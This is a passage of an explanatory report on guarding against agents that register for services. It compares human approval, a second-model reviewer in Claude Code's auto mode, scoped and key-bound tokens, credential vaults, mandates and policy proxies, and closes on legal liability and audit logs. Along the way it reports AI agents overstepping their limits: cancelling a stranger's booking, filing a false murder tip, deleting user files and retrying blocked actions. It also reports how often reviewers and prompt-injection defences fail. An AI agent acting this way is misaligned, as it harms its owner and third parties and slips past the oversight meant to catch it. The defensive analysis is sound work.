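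Many of the other failures came from how skill authors had written the rules. Some left words such as "confirm" undefined, and others put the safety notes at the end of the file, where the agent read them after it had started work. In one skill for security audits, the author told the agent to run a script but forgot to include it, so the agent wrote its own and ran it unreviewed. A separate model had rated every rule in 46 of the 120 skills as well written, so reading the rules wouldn't have revealed the problem.

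All these rules rely on the model to request approval. If the harness instead holds each command until a person approves it, the command waits even when the model fails to request approval or concludes that it doesn't need to.

### What people notice when they approve

Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would accept the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

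An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, and at some point the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

These are Anthropic's own figures, published to justify replacing the approval requests with an automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Even if reviewers actually catch dangerous commands three times as often as these figures suggest, they would still miss more than half.

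Anthropic doesn't report how long people spent on each request. Those times would help separate people who read the command and misjudged it from people who never read it. A clearer description might help the first group, but the second would need fewer requests.

About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

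People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This suggests that they read the plans, but not that they catch more dangers, since many probably just wanted a different design. Approving a plan, like approving a skill, also leaves the agent to choose its later actions. Andrew might have accepted a plan to "look for a way up the waiting list" without imagining that it included removing somebody.

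### How much gets through

Suppose an agent takes n actions, each with a probability p of being harmful, and the reviewer catches a share c of the harmful ones. The expected number of harmful actions that remain is

n × p × (1 − c)

If the chance p that an action is harmful is 1%, an agent that takes 200 actions attempts two harmful ones on average. The 1% is arbitrary and probably too high for most work. A reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful actions misses an average of 200 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.4.

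The formula treats c as fixed, but the tester study suggests that c falls as requests pile up. The table compares a reviewer who always catches 80% of harmful actions with one who catches 80% in the first 50 requests and 20% after that. The last column uses the testers' rates of 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% after that.

| Actions | Harmful actions attempted | Left with a steady 80% | Left with 80%, then 20% | Left with 17%, then 5% |
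|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.00 | 7.70 | 9.44 |

For the reviewer who gets tired, quadrupling the number of actions from 50 to 200 multiplies the remaining harm by 13. At the testers' rates, tiredness hardly matters because they caught so little to begin with.

The formula leaves out how harmful each action is. Blocking one database deletion may matter more than blocking twenty badly named files. It also holds only if the agent stops after a refusal. An agent may instead try to do the same thing with a different command, which gives the reviewer another chance to miss it.

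### Asking only about risky actions

Approval is most useful for actions that nobody can undo. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, says that several developers reported in July that the model had deleted their data. Reading a delete command before approving it takes a few seconds and could save days of work. Requests to read a file or search a website rarely need the same care.

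Suppose that ten of the 200 actions delete, pay, publish or send something, and that these ten contain 1.6 of the two expected harmful actions. If the owner reviews only those ten and catches 17%, about 1.73 harmful actions remain. That is only slightly fewer than the 1.84 left by reviewing everything, but the owner is interrupted 190 fewer times. If the owner catches 80% because the requests are rare and clear, 0.72 remain. It seems plausible that people would be more careful with ten requests than with 200, but the tester study didn't test this.

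Choosing which actions should require approval can be hard. Metadata, the marketing platform, already labels its destructive tools, so approval for those would be easy to set up. But the gym's cancel command is harmless when it cancels Andrew's own booking and harmful when it cancels someone else's, so a rule would have to distinguish between the two or require approval for every cancellation. Anthropic's instruction to Haiku 4.5 not to submit anything destructive was also a rule about a class of actions, and it did not prevent the murder tip.

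The approval request also has to describe the action's effect. If Andrew had seen only "cancel reservation 48213", he might well have accepted it, assuming the number was his own. "Remove another member from the waiting list" would have let him make an informed choice. A language model could write that description, but the model proposing the action shouldn't be the only source, because it may have misunderstood the action.

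### A second model as the reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews most risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. Read-only actions run without review, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can usually reverse. The second model reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

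That model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it then reasons through the action before making the final decision. It receives what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for approval, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the model directly.

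The rules forbid any action that could do serious harm unless the user has authorised it. They don't count a question like "can we fix this?" as permission. A reviewer with a rule like that might have stopped Andrew's agent, since Andrew had asked only whether he could move up.

Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the oversteps. Adding the second look cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent.

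Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study, far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 that a tester had accepted, while testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed.

An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave a far worse result. It used scenarios in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the possible damage wasn't. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions across 128 such scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* One reason was that the reviewer never saw edits to project files, which agents could use to do damage.

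The 11% and 81% figures are both believable because the first test used obviously dangerous commands and the second used cases designed to be ambiguous. The independent test also used the spring version, which Anthropic has since changed. Neither study shows how well people would handle the ambiguous cases. A user who knows which server is a test machine could do better than any model if they read the request.

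The table applies these figures to the same 200 actions.

| Reviewer | Requests to a person | Harmful actions left, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person reviews everything, catching 17%, then 5% | 200 | 1.84 |
| Person reviews ten risky actions, catching 17% | 10 | 1.73 |
| Person reviews ten risky actions, catching 80% | 10 | 0.72 |
| Second model that misses 81% | 0 | 1.62 |
| Second model that misses 17% | 0 | 0.34 |
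| Second model that misses 11% | 0 | 0.22 |
| Second model that misses 17%, then a person who catches 80% of the risky actions | Up to 10 | 0.12 |

The last row optimistically assumes that the person and the model make unrelated mistakes, but a vague instruction may well confuse both. Even so, using both looks like the best choice for an owner who is available to answer ten questions. At a 0.4% rate of wrong blocks, the second model would block fewer than one of the harmless actions.

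Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

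Automated review can also help against planted instructions. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time without review and 5.83% with Codex's own automated review, which OpenAI has since updated. Against Claude models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it, so the models themselves account for most of that result.

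An agent that keeps retrying is more likely to get a forbidden action past a reviewer with a fixed miss rate. If it tries three versions of the action and the reviewer has an 89% chance of catching each, at least one will get through about 30% of the time. Auto mode limits this risk by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers on 14 August, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That seems right, because the reviewer did badly on ambiguous cases.

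### When nobody is there to approve

Requiring approval for every action also defeats the purpose of a background agent because, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* puts it, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". An agent could text its owner, as Instinct does when it needs a login code, but an owner woken at three in the morning is unlikely to examine a shell command carefully.

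When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it can't go back to manual approval after repeated blocks, so the program stops. This is usually fine for code, because the owner can inspect the half-finished work, but it is more of a problem for an agent that has cancelled one hotel booking and not yet made the next.

An agent could instead queue the risky action for approval and carry on with the rest. That works for an email that can wait until morning, but not for a gym class that fills up before the owner checks the queue. The owner could approve some actions in advance, such as booking any class this week for up to $20. This approval covers only a narrow, foreseeable choice, and anything else still has to wait.

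A self-registered agent may not have an owner on record. Until somebody claims the account, the service has nobody to ask for approval, and an approval relayed by the agent is weak evidence that a person gave it. A service that wants a person to approve purchases or deletions therefore has to block those actions on unclaimed accounts.

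## Technical limits that can replace a human reviewer

A block on purchases from unclaimed accounts works even when nobody is awake to approve anything. Services, owners and the software around an agent can set other limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. But such limits also let through foolish requests if the rules permit them.

### Scope, lifetime and spending caps

A read-only token can't be used to delete data, no matter who holds it or what the agent has been misled into trying by text on a web page. But a token's scope permits every action it includes. An agent that books gym classes probably also needs to cancel them, and a scope called "manage bookings" would also have permitted changes to the stranger's place on Andrew's waiting list.

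A token's scope can also grow without anyone changing the token. The forum post *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* comes from someone who runs a website for a family tyre shop in Brazil. In 2021 they created an unrestricted Google key to show maps on the public site. In late 2025 they turned on Google's Gemini models for a small internal tool, which gave every unrestricted key in the project access to Gemini. On 10 June 2026, Google charged their card $7,500 within an hour. This is only the poster's account, but a key restricted to maps would have avoided the problem.

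If a token has a short lifetime, a thief who finds it in last month's log can't use it. A short lifetime helps much less against thieves who test a stolen credential within ten seconds, and very little if they also have the refresh token.

A spending cap limits the bill directly, but not exactly. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* announces monthly caps that take effect about ten minutes late, and customers pay for what they use in the meantime. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that a cap resets at the start of each budget period and the paused service starts again. If nobody has cancelled a stolen key by then, the thief can keep using it. A thief who uses up the cap also stops the owner's application from working until the cap resets or the owner lifts it.

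### How much one stolen token can cost

These limits combine into a simple bound on the loss from one token:

loss ≤ min(C, r × t)

C is the spending cap, r is the fastest rate at which a thief can do damage, and t is the time from the theft until the token expires or somebody cancels it. Without a cap, only r × t limits the damage. Without an expiry date, t depends on how soon somebody notices the theft.

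Three published cases give some idea of r. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports a bill of $82,314.44 for the key stolen in Mexico, or about $1,715 an hour. METR's attacker spent an average of roughly $1,190 an hour over three weeks. The tyre shop had the highest rate, $7,500 in an hour, although Google may have been charging for usage that took longer.

| Account | Bound at $1,715 an hour | Bound at $7,500 an hour |
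|---|---|---|
| $100 cap that works instantly | $100 | $100 |
| $100 cap that works ten minutes late | $386 | $1,350 |
| No cap, token expires after 60 minutes | $1,715 | $7,500 |
| No cap or expiry, owner cancels after three weeks | $864,000 | $3.78 million |

When the cap takes effect late, most of the loss comes from the delay, so lowering the cap from $100 to $50 would save only $50. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below what they can afford, but that doesn't help much if a thief can spend several times the cap in ten minutes.

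The first row resembles Stripe's default limit of $100 a month per provider, if that limit stops usage as well as payments. Because the limit resets each month, a theft that goes unnoticed for a year could cost $1,200.

Cloudflare's temporary account is safer for its user than the third row suggests, because Cloudflare has no card to charge, so the user's C is effectively zero. The user can lose whatever the agent stored there, but Cloudflare pays for the computing. For a 60-minute token on an ordinary paid account, the bound would be the full $1,715 or $7,500.

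In the formula, t is measured from the theft, and an alert may arrive much later. TechRadar describes a solo developer who cancelled a leaked Google key within minutes of a billing alert. Google's billing system reports usage late, so the charges had already reached $15,400.

A service can also lower r by limiting the rate of requests. If a request costs at most ten cents and the service accepts ten a minute, a thief can spend no more than $60 an hour. Over three weeks that is about $30,000, which is still a lot but far less than METR's attacker used.

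The bound works for bills because they build up over time. But a single request may be enough to delete a database or copy a customer list, which no realistic expiry time prevents. For this kind of harm, the token's scope matters much more than its cap or lifetime.

### Keeping the token away from the model

A credential vault stores tokens outside the agent and attaches them to requests, so the model never sees them. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one for agents in healthcare. Each agent runs in a container, and a small proxy program next to it holds the keys. A request to a language model goes like this:

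1. The agent sends the request, without a key, to an address on its own machine.
2. The proxy checks the destination, the size of the request and how many requests the agent has made.
3. The proxy adds the API key and forwards the request to the model's provider.
4. The proxy passes the reply back to the agent.

An audit before this change found keys in startup scripts, settings files and project folders. With the proxy in place, the agent's container holds no keys. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy, but can't copy the keys.

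The same design can restrict where a token goes. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) give the example of Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic. Each service has a "connector", a record of its web address, the secret and the header that carries it. The agent's code receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to the declared address, software outside its sandbox adds the secret. Requests to any other address go out without it.

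For self-registration, the vault would have to collect the new token itself, as Stripe's command-line program does. It could then record the service's address as the only place to send that token. If the agent had signed up at a fake site, the vault would send that site only the token it had issued, which gives the attacker nothing new. The agent must not be able to edit the recorded address later, or a planted instruction could redirect the token.

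Vaults don't seem to be standard yet. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* concludes that agent software still handles secrets in ad hoc ways. It adds that sharing work among several agents makes it harder to give each one only the access it needs.

### The test of Corvic's vault

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested whether code inside Corvic's sandbox could find or leak a credential. They ran two experiments with one connector each, and wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand. All 16 probes scored for security came out as expected.

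The most important probe used the GitHub connector. Code that contained no token sent GitHub a request to identify the user it was acting for, and GitHub returned an account. If that request had failed, the other results would have meant little, because a sandbox with no network connection doesn't leak anything either.

The code also called three public services that repeat back each request they receive, and none of the replies contained a token. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of credentials even with the GitHub connector attached. Inside the sandbox, the code checked 20 environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files and found no secrets. It couldn't reach the internal addresses where programs on Amazon's and Google's cloud machines can often get temporary credentials.

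The other connector, for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic database, FRED, didn't work. FRED requires the key in the web address, but the connector was set to put it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. No key leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored the failure separately from the security probes. It would still be a nuisance for an unattended agent, which can't see how the vault attaches the key and so may not be able to work out why the request fails. Its user may then be tempted to paste the key into the chat instead.

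The vault's own makers ran sixteen probes, which is a fairly small test. They didn't try redirects, in which a server sends a request on to another address, and a vault that doesn't check the new address might send the token with it. They also didn't test a hostile or compromised service at the declared address, which could repeat the token in an error message. The model would then read the token unless the vault removed it first.

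Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. The score for a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a token that gives too much access fell only from 20 to 15. The vault hides the token but doesn't change what GitHub lets it do, so an agent can still delete a repository if its token allows that.

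The drop in the score for planted instructions from 25 to 12 looks generous, because none of the 16 probes involved a planted instruction and the scores are the researchers' own judgement. The researchers suggest running a standard prompt injection test against an agent with a vault, which would be much better evidence.

### Tokens that need a private key

A service can also issue tokens that are useless when copied. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth standard from September 2023, does this by tying each token to a private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out the steps:

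1. The agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key, and signs its token request with the private key.
2. The service issues a token that works only with that key pair.
3. With every later request, the software sends the token and a newly signed proof.
4. The service checks that the signature matches the public key and that the proof belongs to this request.

The content of a proof is short. This example, from the standard, accompanies a request for a token:

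```
{
  "jti": "-BwC3ESc6acc2lTc",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://server.example.com/token",
  "iat": 1562262616
}
```

Each proof contains a unique identifier, the type of request, its address and the time. Once the agent has a token, each proof also includes a hash of that token. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce a new proof. An old proof won't work at another address or after the service's time limit, and the service can reject a repeated identifier.

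DPoP would also have made Moltbook's database leak much less serious, because the service needs to store only the public keys. DPoP wouldn't stop someone who could write to the tables, and neither would hashing API keys.

The private key needs better protection than the token had. If the agent saves the key and the token in the same folder, malware like that in the Nx packages can steal both. Many computers and phones have secure hardware that can sign with a key without revealing it, and browsers offer a weaker software version.

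A key that nobody can copy doesn't protect against an agent that has been tricked into misusing it. Fett and colleagues describe a similar problem in browsers, where a malicious script inside a web application can't read the key but can ask the browser to sign with it. They treat this as out of scope because DPoP has no practical defence against it. The script can also collect proofs dated in the future and send them elsewhere with the token, unless the service requires each proof to include a recent value that the service chose.

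A proof doesn't cover the body of the request either, so it can show that the agent meant to call the payments URL, but not that the agent meant to pay $5,000.

DPoP doesn't require a person, so it suits agents that register themselves. According to WorkOS, the social network Bluesky already requires it for every request made with an OAuth token. A service with existing API keys would need to add support for DPoP signatures, and so would every agent's software.

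### A mandate from the owner

*Agent Authenticator*, published in November 2026 by the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, combines key-bound tokens with instructions signed by the agent's owner. The proposal adapts passkeys, which let people log in with a key on their phone or laptop. A passkey works only on the site it was made for, and the browser checks which site is asking, so a convincing fake can't collect a usable login. But a person has to confirm each passkey login, and an unattended agent has no one there to do it.

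In the proposed design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The runtime, the software that starts the agent and controls its network connections, sends the authenticator the address of the site the agent is connected to. The model can't supply or change that address. If a planted instruction sends the agent to a site that imitates GitHub, the authenticator has no key for that site, so it signs nothing.

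Before the agent can use a key, its owner signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists what the agent may do, where and until when. For the developer of the Pacman game, it might contain something like this:

```
service:         GitHub
repository:      pacman-game
allowed:         read issues, propose changes
ask me first:    publish a release
expires:         31 December
```

The request to open the author's private repositories would have failed, because the mandate covers only the game. Before publishing a release, the agent would have to wait while the authenticator sent a summary to the owner's phone. The owner's passkey would sign that one action, so nobody could reuse the approval for another action.

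The service checks the mandate and any approval itself, so an agent can't bypass them by forgetting to ask. The approval request also goes to the right person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash asked a stranger to approve wiping its email setup. With the authenticator, a stranger's approval would not be valid, but the authenticator would protect only actions on a service, and Ash wiped a setup on its own machine.

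Ganesan compared the design with five real incidents. He expects it would have blocked the credential theft in the Nx attack, because no credentials would have been on the disk. He also expects it to block Shai-Hulud, a worm that used stolen tokens to publish copies of itself in its victims' software packages, because each publication would need the owner's approval.

These are predictions about a design that nobody has fully built. *Agent Authenticator* contains no measurements of speed, cost or ease of use. Some of the design's protection also depends on software that could fail. Secure hardware can keep a key from being copied, but most desktop systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. Malware with administrator rights could therefore pose as the agent.

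Like any other scope, a mandate that lets the agent cancel bookings also lets it cancel the wrong one. Listing cancellations under "ask me first" would help only if the owner read the request, and Ganesan acknowledges that nobody has tested whether people would do so. The low refusal rate among Anthropic's paid testers suggests that the list should be very short.

The design also requires a person at sign-up, because the agent can't use a new credential until its owner has signed a mandate for it. An agent that needs fifteen services would presumably need fifteen signatures, though that is much less work than approving every action.

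### AAuth and its missions

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) describes an approach that fits self-registration better. AAuth gives every agent its own identifier and signing key, and the agent signs each request. The signature covers the request type, site and path, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere. AAuth has no bearer tokens. Unlike DPoP, it also doesn't require the agent to get a token from the service first, because the agent's first request can serve as its registration.

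The signature shows that the same agent has returned, but not that it is honest. An agent that runs on its owner's domain can issue its own identity, so someone with a domain could presumably create thousands of them. A service would still need some of the earlier defences against mass sign-ups.

For anything that requires its owner's consent, the agent goes through a "person server" that the owner has chosen. The owner can approve a mission there, which is a prose description of what the agent should accomplish. The server logs the agent's requests and compares new ones with the mission.

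A mission leaves much more to judgement than a mandate does. Hardt argues that fixed rules can determine whether an agent has permission to read a file, but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. The person server can send that second question to the owner or to an AI model acting for them. AAuth therefore still depends on a reviewer, and the earlier results on tired people and overly trusting models apply here too.

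The agent can also influence the answer, because it proposes the mission and explains why it needs access. Hardt requires the person server to keep the agent's explanation visibly separate from the service's own description. He also warns that an agent could get approval for a modest mission and then widen it in small steps until it covers something the owner would have refused at the start.

Services enforce the permissions in the token they receive. A mission can also include a list of approved tools, such as a command line, but nothing in AAuth stops the agent from using other tools on its own machine. Hardt calls the token AAuth's only hard control. The token could keep an agent out of a private repository, but it couldn't stop the agent from deleting its owner's files.

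Tokens that identify an agent typically last one hour and at most 24, according to *AAuth Bootstrap Guidance* (Hardt, 2026). For many agents, Hardt recommends a temporary key that signs ordinary requests and a permanent key that only renews the agent's token, so a leaked temporary key is useful for no longer than one token lasts. Agents that issue their own identities lack this protection because they use a single key for everything. The May version had no advice yet for desktop applications. OpenClaw agents usually run on their owners' computers, so they would probably fall under one of these two cases.

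AAuth is a working draft that Hardt last updated on 25 September. It lists four implementations in different programming languages and describes all of them as "exploratory".

### Rules and network limits outside the model

A proxy that already handles every request can also check what each request does. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the site, the type of request, the path, the format of the data, the amount and the user's own permissions, all with fixed rules outside the model. For Andrew's gym, the rules might be:

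```
allow   view classes
allow   book a class       up to $20, three a week
allow   cancel a booking   only if this agent made it
deny    everything else
```

To apply the third rule, the proxy would keep the booking numbers from the agent's own reservations. It would have blocked the agent from cancelling the stranger's place, whatever the agent's reason. It would also block the agent from cancelling a class that Andrew had booked by phone, so he would have to cancel that himself. The gym's server is a better place for the check, since the gym knows who made each booking, but Andrew can't fix that server.

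*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a credential vault based on this idea. The model can use a credential only through a set of narrowly defined calls, which a trusted program on the same machine checks and carries out. The program also keeps a record that would reveal later tampering. The paper presents a prototype and a plan for testing it against prompt injection and misuse, so its effectiveness is still unclear.

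Someone has to write the rules, which is easy for a gym and much harder for an agent that browses the open web. A rule against submitting forms would have stopped the false murder tip, but it might also have blocked ordinary search boxes. The owner could allow searches one site at a time, but would then be doing the reviewer's work in advance.

CaMeL, which Kenney and colleagues cite as a way to enforce such policies, is more systematic. It works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone, so text that the agent reads later can't add a step. This is difficult to combine with self-registration, because if the user's request is "read skill.md and follow the instructions", the steps have to come from the web page. Either the user would need to trust that page as much as their own request, or the software would need a fixed sign-up procedure that takes only addresses and other data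 from the page. auth.md's structured files would make the second option easier.

Network restrictions are simpler because they mainly check a request's destination. One such restriction protected OpenDevin's private file in the README tests. An allow-list permits connections to named sites and blocks all others, which also stops many malicious skills from downloading their programs.

Attackers can still send data out through a permitted site. The Pacman attack and the Nx malware both sent data out through GitHub, which a developer's allow-list would normally include. The healthcare proxy's limit on request size would slow the theft of a large database, but an API key is short enough to fit in almost any message.

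An allow-list also conflicts with self-registration, because it blocks services the owner hasn't thought of. The owner could let the agent explore unfamiliar sites from a separate sandbox with no private files or existing tokens. The agent could open an account and test the service from the sandbox, and the owner could add the site to the main list later. Cloudflare's temporary accounts would work well in such a sandbox.

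Restricting where a token can be used from is a separate measure, and it can fail too. TechRadar reports that a Japanese company faced about $128,000 in unauthorised Gemini charges even though its firewall restricted access by internet address. The report doesn't explain how the thief got around this. But a firewall protects the company's own network, and a thief with a copied key can contact Google directly, so the restriction has to be on the key itself.

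### Which limits help against which failures

The table compares these limits against four failures: a stolen token, a hostile document, a tricked agent and an overreaching agent. A hostile document contains instructions for the agent to do something harmful on its own machine, such as run a malicious program. A tricked agent uses its own valid token for an attacker, while an overreaching agent goes too far without an attacker's involvement.

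Stolen tokens are the easiest of these threats to deal with, and several of the measures against them need no decision from the owner. Hostile documents are harder because much of the damage happens before the agent contacts a service. Signing a skill file helps if an outsider changed the file, but not if its author is the attacker. Most of the protection against tricked and overreaching agents comes from permissions and rules that somebody had to choose in advance.

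| Limit | Hostile document | Stolen token | Tricked agent | Overreaching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Doesn't stop local commands | Thief gets only the permitted actions | Blocks actions outside the scope | Blocks actions outside the scope |
| Short lifetime | No help | Limits the thief's time | Little help, since the agent can renew | Little help |
| Spending cap | Limits purchases | Limits the bill | Limits the bill | Limits the bill |
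| Credential vault | Keeps stored tokens out of reach | Prevents most copying | Withholds the token from undeclared sites | No help |
| DPoP | No help | Copy fails without the private key | No help | No help |
| Agent Authenticator (design only) | Keeps keys out of reach | Copy fails without the private key | Blocks actions outside the mandate; owner approves listed ones | The same |
| AAuth (draft) | No help | Copy fails without the private key | Blocks access outside the token's permissions | The same; person server may question other requests |
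| Policy checks | Only for requests that pass through the proxy | No help if the thief can contact the service directly | Block what the rules forbid | Block what the rules forbid |
| Network restrictions | Block unlisted downloads and uploads | Help if the key works only from certain addresses | Block unlisted sites | Block unlisted sites |

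## Who answers for an account that an agent opened

When these limits fail, a service needs someone who will pay for the damage and stop the agent from causing more. A person who opens an account normally accepts the service's terms first, but if an agent opens it, it's possible that no person has read them.

### Accepting terms by running a command

When Wrangler suggests that an agent rerun its command with `--temporary`, the message mentions a temporary account and a claim link, but no terms. In Cloudflare's sample output, the second run prints "Continuing means you accept Cloudflare's Terms of Service", immediately followed by the new account's details. Agents usually see a command's output only after the command finishes, so the agent has probably accepted the terms before it reads the notice.

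In Cloudflare's sample prompt for this feature, the user requests a simple program, names Wrangler and ends with "Do not ask me questions." A user who pastes this prompt has chosen Cloudflare, but has also told the agent not to ask about the terms.

Cloudflare is stricter with platforms that create temporary accounts for their own users. The platform must get the user to accept the terms and privacy policy before it sets the `acceptTermsOfService` field to "yes". Cloudflare can't tell from the field whether the user accepted, so it has to trust the platform. The Stripe scheme also requires the user to accept. Cloudflare probably relies on a program's confirmation for the Wrangler accounts because they last an hour and have no payment card attached.

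### What American law covers

In the United States, a program can make a binding contract for the person who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents". These are programs that start or respond to transactions without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The drafters' comments treat the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

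Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody can escape a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. E-SIGN leaves the question of attribution to other law. UETA accepts any kind of evidence that an electronic record was a person's act.

A user who pasted in Cloudflare's prompt would have trouble denying responsibility, because they told the agent which tool to use. Responsibility is less clear if the user says only "put this online" and the agent picks a host they have never heard of. UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent would stay within its preset programming. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might change this, and left courts to adapt the definition. The hardest case is probably an agent that opens an account because of an instruction planted in a web page, since the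 user's tool made the request but a stranger wrote the instruction. American courts don't seem to have settled either of the last two cases.

Another open question is whether a line that only a program read gives the program's user notice of a service's terms. Courts usually enforce online terms if the customer had reasonably clear notice of them and did something that showed agreement. What a human employee learns at work generally counts as known to the employer, but software isn't legally an agent in the way an employee is.

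A person who later claims the account might approve the agent's acceptance of the terms after the fact, which lawyers call ratification. For this to happen, the person generally has to know the important facts. So someone who claimed an account to keep a test page wouldn't obviously become responsible for a fake login page that the agent had also put there.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 Canadian decision Moffatt v Air Canada, in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The decision makes it harder for any company to blame its software, but the airline had deployed the chatbot itself, and the dispute wasn't about an account the chatbot had opened.

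A victim of spam or fraud never agreed to the service's terms, so a claim against the agent's owner would normally rest on negligence or a similar rule. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. If they are right, an owner couldn't avoid liability just because nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. There is still disagreement over whether the person who deploys an agent should be liable even if they weren't careless.

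### Why a log may not identify the agent or its owner

An agent that logs in with its owner's password leaves the same log entries as the owner. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, a bank's systems can't tell the agent from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions, with no limits of its own and no separate audit trail.

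An agent that registers itself has its own account and token, so its actions don't get mixed up with its owner's, but the service may not know who the owner is. The token also doesn't prove that the agent took a given action, since a thief may have a copy.

In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommend giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. They consider this harder for consumer services, which have little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. They also warn that sharing credentials undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show that someone took an action they later deny.

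### What a record of delegation needs

A useful record shows who authorised the agent, what they allowed it to do and what it did. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to email her club's members, and the assistant passes the job to a second agent, which opens an account with an email service. The record might look like this:

```
acting for:    Ana, who signed in on 3 November
passed on by:  agent-12
agent:         agent-41
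allowed:       open one account, send 50 emails a day
expires:       10 November
action:        tried to send 400 emails on 4 November
result:        service accepted the request
```

This shows that agent-41 exceeded its limit and that the service let it. An investigator reading the record needs the "allowed" line to tell whether Ana had approved 400 emails, and the "passed on by" line to tell whether the first agent had garbled her request.

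*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to carry this information. Each step in the chain is signed, and an agent can't give another agent permissions that it doesn't have itself. Every chain has to start with a person or organisation. For low-risk actions, however, a cryptographic key is enough to identify that party, and anyone can create one, so an unbroken chain of signatures may lead back to somebody with no known name. AIP is one person's draft, and it expires on 12 December unless Singla renews it.

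Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set five conditions for a sound audit. The record must show the relevant actions, their context, whether they complied with the rules, and who was responsible, and it must be protected against tampering. They also prove that if the record omits a field a rule depends on, no other logging can show whether the agent followed that rule. For example, a rule that Ana must approve purchases can't be checked if the log has no field for approvals.

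The agent shouldn't be able to edit this record. A digital signature reveals later changes to an entry, but it doesn't show that the entry was true when it was signed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends relying on logs from the system that received the agent's requests and treating the agent's report as a claim. In Ana's case, the email service can confirm the 400 messages but would still need her signed limit of 50.

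### What *Auditable Agents* measured

Nian and colleagues report results from three tools. The first scanned six open-source agent projects, produced 617 security findings and rated 44% of them critical. About 64% of the findings involved tools that accept the model's input without checking it. The researchers argue that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan didn't test whether anyone could reconstruct what the agents had done.

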